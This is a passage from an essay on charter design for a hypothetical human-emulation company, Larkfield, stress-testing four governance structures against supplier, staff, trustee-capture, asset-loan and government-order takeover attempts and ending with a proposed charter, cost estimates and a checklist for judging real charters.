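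This needs consent under charters A and B and a board vote under C and D, but the chief executive does not ask. Charter A fails the test. Its trustees have no engineers and no right to monthly accounts, so they may find out only when the yearly accounts arrive, and by then any order to stop would go to the copies.

Directors who see monthly accounts are more likely to notice two extra copies, because the copies raise the computing bill by a fifth. Under charter B, any shared director who notices can tell the four directors outside the company, and together the five can dismiss the chief executive. Under charters C and D, the four directors elected by the trustees can order a stop at the next meeting. If one of their seats is empty, the vote may tie at 3–3, and the chief executive can then break the tie unless the charter forbids doing so in a conflict of interest.

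Outsiders would see experienced people leave while Larkfield advertised no jobs. The accounts would eventually show the computing bill rising from $50 million to $175 million a month.

#### Friends of the chief executive fill the trustee seats

Nobody has to break a rule here. Trustees looking for a successor ask the chief executive, who knows the field, to suggest names.

Charter A replaces one trustee a year, so making three friendly appointments takes a little over two years. The enforcer can sue over a breach of the deed, but appointing an agreeable trustee is not a breach. Under charter B, the chief executive votes on new directors of the charity. If the five shared directors vote together, they choose every successor from the first vacancy onward. The attorney general would probably need evidence of misconduct to intervene.

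Charters C and D can fail within a year because all five trustees' terms end in that time. The removal clause offers no protection in this case because the founders, with 25 percent of the votes, can block an 85 percent majority and are unlikely to remove trustees who agree with them.

Outsiders should check whether new trustees have worked for, invested with or received grants from the chief executive. They should also check who is consulted before an appointment. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on the Anthropic board committee that gets advance notice of new trustees. Stock exchange rules normally require independent members, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board. Nothing suggests that she has influenced the choice of trustees, and the right to notice does not let the committee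 block an appointment.

The same story reports that Anthropic will divide its board into three groups with three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. This would slow anyone trying to take over the board through elections. But the trustees, who elect most of the directors, serve one-year terms.

#### A buyer takes the assets and leaves the shares

A foreign company offers $6 billion for the templates, software and scanners. The Delaware Code's *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure* requires the board to approve a sale of substantially all the assets, and holders of a majority of the voting stock to approve it at a meeting called with at least 20 days' notice. The trustees can refuse the sale under charter A, and the charity can refuse it under B. Under C and D, the four directors elected by the trustees can refuse it, and D's public office can also object.

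The buyer might try to avoid the shareholder vote by asking for the templates alone. Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide* explains that "substantially all" has no fixed percentage. Courts ask whether the assets are vital to the company and whether selling them is out of the ordinary and affects its existence and purpose. Two human templates would probably qualify, but a drafter should settle this in the charter rather than leave it to a judge.

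A loan is the more dangerous route. Suppose the buyer lends Larkfield $300 million for six months, secured on the templates. Under Delaware law, Larkfield can pledge the templates without a shareholder vote unless its certificate requires one. If Larkfield can't repay the loan, the buyer can take the templates, also without a vote.

Older charters gave more protection against a company handing pledged assets to its creditors without a shareholder vote. The charter of a company called Stream required a vote by one class of shareholders before the company disposed of substantially all its assets or intellectual property. The Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether that requirement still applied when an insolvent company transferred pledged assets to its creditors. The court found no exception for insolvent companies, according to Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder approval is required under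 Delaware law*.

Delaware then changed the law. If a charter provision took effect in August 2023 or later, a general right to vote on sales does not cover a lender's seizure of pledged assets, or a deal in which the board hands them over to clear the debt, unless the provision expressly mentions such transactions. When the board hands over assets this way, they must be worth no more than the debt being cleared. But if the board misjudges what they are worth, a recipient who gave value in good faith can still keep them, so a court can stop the transfer only before it happens.

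Charters A and B withstand this attempt if the guardians refuse to let Larkfield pledge the templates. Charter C leaves that decision to the board. If a board seat is empty, the chief executive could approve the pledge with a casting vote, and Larkfield could lose the templates in six months.

Charter D has the same weakness, and the loan exposes a gap in its golden share. The public office can object when the company proposes to give a foreign party control, but here a lender takes control. The longer golden share drafted earlier has the same gap. Both shares should cover any pledge of a template to a foreign lender, so that the office can object before the company borrows.

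American lenders normally register their claims over a company's assets in a public file. An outsider who checked the file regularly could discover a loan months before the lender seized any assets.

#### A government orders priority use

Larkfield receives an order to run its copies on defence work before anything else. Nobody at the company votes on whether to obey, and no charter can block a lawful order. The order could take effect within days, while a court challenge might take months.

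Trustees under charter A could sue, explain their objections publicly if secrecy law allowed it, and refuse to approve new templates. The charity could do the same under B, perhaps with support from the state attorney general. Under C, the trustees would only be notified, possibly after the work had begun. Charter D would also make the order harder to escape, because the company would have to tell a public office before sending an emulation abroad, and officials could object. Export law might prevent the move anyway.

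Early signs might include the supplier moving Larkfield's computers to a guarded site, or managers with security clearance taking over from those without it.

### The results

In this table, "holds" means the attempt does not succeed, "delays" means the guardians keep the templates but the project stops, and "fails" means the people making the attempt get what they want. All times are invented.

| Attempt | Charter A | Charter B | Charter C | Charter D | Early sign |
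|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier withholds computers | Fails in 6 months | Fails in 6 months | Fails in 6 months | Fails in 6 months | One supplier, too little cash to move |
| Staff threaten to leave | Delays | Fails in days | Fails in 30 days if the supplier joins in | Same as C | Supplier hires emulation engineers |
| Loyal copies replace staff | Fails in 12 weeks | Holds if one shared director speaks up | Holds if all four seats are filled | Same as C | Departures but no job adverts |
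| Friends fill trustee seats | Fails in just over 2 years | Fails from the first vacancy | Fails within a year | Same as C | New trustees with ties to the chief executive |
| Buyer takes the assets | Holds if trustees refuse the loan | Holds if the charity refuses the loan | Can fail in 6 months, through a loan | Office can stop a sale, but a loan can succeed | A lender registers a claim on the templates |
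| Government orders priority use | Fails in days | Fails in days | Fails in days | Fails in days, with less chance of moving copies abroad | Computers move to a guarded site |

The supplier and the government can each take control under any of the four charters because neither needs a vote at Larkfield. The golden share makes little difference, since it affects only transfers abroad.

Some of these results depend on small details. If Larkfield had $510 million in the bank instead of $390 million, it could last until a new supplier was ready, and all four charters would survive the first attempt. If charter B had no shared directors, the chief executive could not choose the charity's new members, but the charity would be slower to notice the copies.

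### The combination that fails least often

Charter A is the best starting point because suppliers, staff and buyers can never acquire votes for directors. It needs better information, more varied trustees and enough money to survive a dispute. A fifth charter could combine these:

Under the draft charter, a purpose trust holds every share that votes for directors. Investors' shares vote only on dismissing trustees. Holders of 75 percent of those shares, leaving out shares held by founders, executives and suppliers, can dismiss one trustee in any 12 months, in two ballots six months apart. Two outside institutions and the donors' families each choose one trustee, and the trustees choose the other two. One term ends each year, and whoever chose a dismissed trustee chooses the replacement. The company and its subsidiaries need the consent of three trustees for any protected decision, and silence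 counts as refusal. No template may secure a loan. These rules also apply to transactions under section 272(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law. A second supplier can start running the templates within two weeks, and the trustees control a reserve that covers 12 months of normal spending. Suppliers send monthly computing bills directly to the trustees, the investors and two independent enforcers. The trustees' own engineers can inspect and pause the machines. The enforcers, the donors' families and the emulations' custodian can sue. The company offers no golden share, but if a government insists on one, the trustees may agree only to the narrow version, extended to cover foreign loans.

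Paragraph 3 mentions subsidiaries because a Delaware company can transfer its assets to a wholly owned subsidiary without a shareholder vote, unless its certificate requires one. The paragraph also bans outright any loan secured on templates, because trustees who are short of money might otherwise approve one.

Under this charter, having a second supplier prevents the first from taking control, unless the two act together or depend on the same chip maker. The engineers would notice unauthorised copies within days. A buyer would need the support of three trustees. A chief executive could still win over three trustees, but an outside institution or a donor's family would have chosen at least one of them.

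Two attempts remain dangerous. If 180 people leave, the trustees can protect the templates and pay replacements for a year, but they may not find anyone who can continue the work. If a government orders priority use, the trustees can only challenge the order, publicise it where the law allows, and refuse to make more templates. The combination holds against four attempts, delays one and fails against one.

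#### What it costs

The second supplier would charge $10 million a month to stand ready, or $600 million over five years. The trustees' staff and lawyers would cost another $100 million. The reserve would hold $1.08 billion that Larkfield could not spend on research. Larkfield would therefore have to raise almost $11.8 billion instead of $10 billion to do the same work.

Investors would probably also pay less for shares with so few votes. Suppose they would value Larkfield at $30 billion before their investment if its shares had ordinary votes. They would then receive 25 percent of it for $10 billion. If the weaker voting rights reduced that valuation by 15 percent, to $25.5 billion, they would receive about 32 percent for $11.8 billion.

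Large companies have bought shares that carry no general vote. Zinner lists seven, including Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, that together bought $26 billion of such shares in Anthropic alongside its listing. But five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, and Larkfield should not want most of its money to come from suppliers.

The charter would also make Larkfield slower. Its trustees would take up to 30 days to consider a licence that a rival could sign in a week, so Larkfield might miss a good offer or hold up a useful medical project. Pausing a machine would be quick, but most other protected decisions would take weeks.

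Weak accountability is the hardest drawback to reduce. Investors would put in almost $12 billion but could need years to remove three honest but incompetent trustees. The enforcers could sue over neglect but not over poor judgement. The institutions that appointed the trustees would lose nothing if Larkfield failed.

### The case for an ordinary investor-controlled company

Investors have a strong reason to watch the chief executive, because the 25 loyal copies would cost Larkfield $750 million of investors' money in the first year. If investors had ordinary votes, a majority could replace the board at the next election, or sooner if the charter allowed it. The chief executive's friends would have no trustee seats to fill, and the company could spend all $10 billion on its work. Judges, lenders and employees would also understand this structure better than a special trust.

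Guardians have a poor record by comparison. Ben & Jerry's directors and OpenAI's old board both had strong legal powers but lost. Fried and Reiter predict that few other companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They add that guardians at one or two companies may do society little good, because rivals without guardians will take up the profitable projects those companies refuse. For example, if Larkfield refused to sell a government exclusive access to a template, a competitor might soon agree.

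On this view, the law should set the limits for every emulation company. Legislators can forbid exclusive military access or require consent for each new copy, and voters can replace those legislators. Larkfield's five trustees would make decisions for the public without being elected.

This is a good argument in a country that has such laws and enforces them, but no country appears to have them for emulation yet. Without them, investors who control the company can profit by selling a template, while the people this harms may have no votes and no right to sue. Investor control would also be a weak defense against some of the six attempts. The buyer could offer a high enough price, and the supplier could buy shares as well as threaten to withhold computers. Rivals with fewer scruples matter less while Larkfield has the only human templates, but that advantage would not last.

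An ordinary company is a reasonable choice for a project that makes only tracing software or insect emulations and has no plans to go further. A project that intends to make human templates should put guardians in place first. If governments later pass strong laws, the trustees and the court could shorten the list of protected decisions.

### A checklist for judging a real charter

A test can start with all the governing documents, because a company's certificate alone may not reveal who controls it. Fried and Reiter examined a version of Anthropic's certificate that referred to matters listed in an unpublished investors' agreement. Those matters could require approval from 61 percent of the directors or from one director elected by investors. The trust's four seats out of seven are only 57 percent, so its directors might have been able to block a decision on these matters but not make one.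 loops found that a later version had dropped this rule.

Anthropic published its trust and founder agreements when it filed for its listing in October 2026, about three years after it announced the trust. Rijo found them among 33 exhibits, along with two agreements that give the chief executive a permanent right to vote two charities' shares. The company blacked out some terms of its supplier contracts, including prices, capacity targets and the prices at which some debt converts into shares. Prices for computers can usually stay private, but conversion prices matter more because they help determine how much of the company a lender could own.

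An emulation project should publish these documents before it chooses its first donor:

| Document | What to check |
|---|---|
| Certificate and bylaws | Votes of each class, board size, ties, and rules for amendments |
| Trust deed or nonprofit's founding documents | Purpose, appointments, removal, and who can sue |
| Voting, founder and investor agreements, including proxies | Promises to vote a certain way, and extra vetoes |
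| Supplier, loan and licence contracts | Exclusivity, notice periods, defaults and rights to shares |
| Register of guardians | Who chose them, when their terms end, and their other jobs and investments |
| Record of protected decisions | Each request, the guardians' answer and their reasons |
| Record of official requests | What each government asked for, as far as the law allows |

Customers' names, keyholders' identities and details of the security systems can stay private as long as the enforcers can see them. A summary of anything else, in place of the full text, should make readers suspicious.

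Then ask these questions:

1. Who could elect a majority of the board tomorrow, counting only the guardians now in office?
2. Is that majority enough to take a protected decision, or only to block one?
3. Could anyone outnumber the guardians' directors by enlarging the board? Anthropic's certificate required the trust's consent to change the board's size, unless the trust would elect at least half of any new seats.
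4. What happens if a guardian's seat is empty for six months, and who breaks a tie?
5. Could the chief executive's friends fill most of the guardians' seats without breaking a rule, and how soon?
6. Who can remove the guardians, and does anyone who wants exclusive access hold the deciding votes?
7. Does the charter cover licences, loans, subsidiaries and a lender's seizure of assets, as well as sales?
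8. How long could the project survive without its largest supplier or funder? The answer should be longer than the time it needs to replace them.
9. Can the guardians see the computing bill and pause the machines without asking the chief executive?
10. If most of the staff left tomorrow, who would have the passwords, and who could keep the emulations safe?
11. Could copied employees, or an emulation of a founder, gain votes or control of the machines?
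12. Who can sue if the guardians do nothing, and who pays for the case?
13. What could the government already order the project to do, and would a golden share make that easier?
14. Have the guardians ever refused the chief executive anything important, and did the refusal last?
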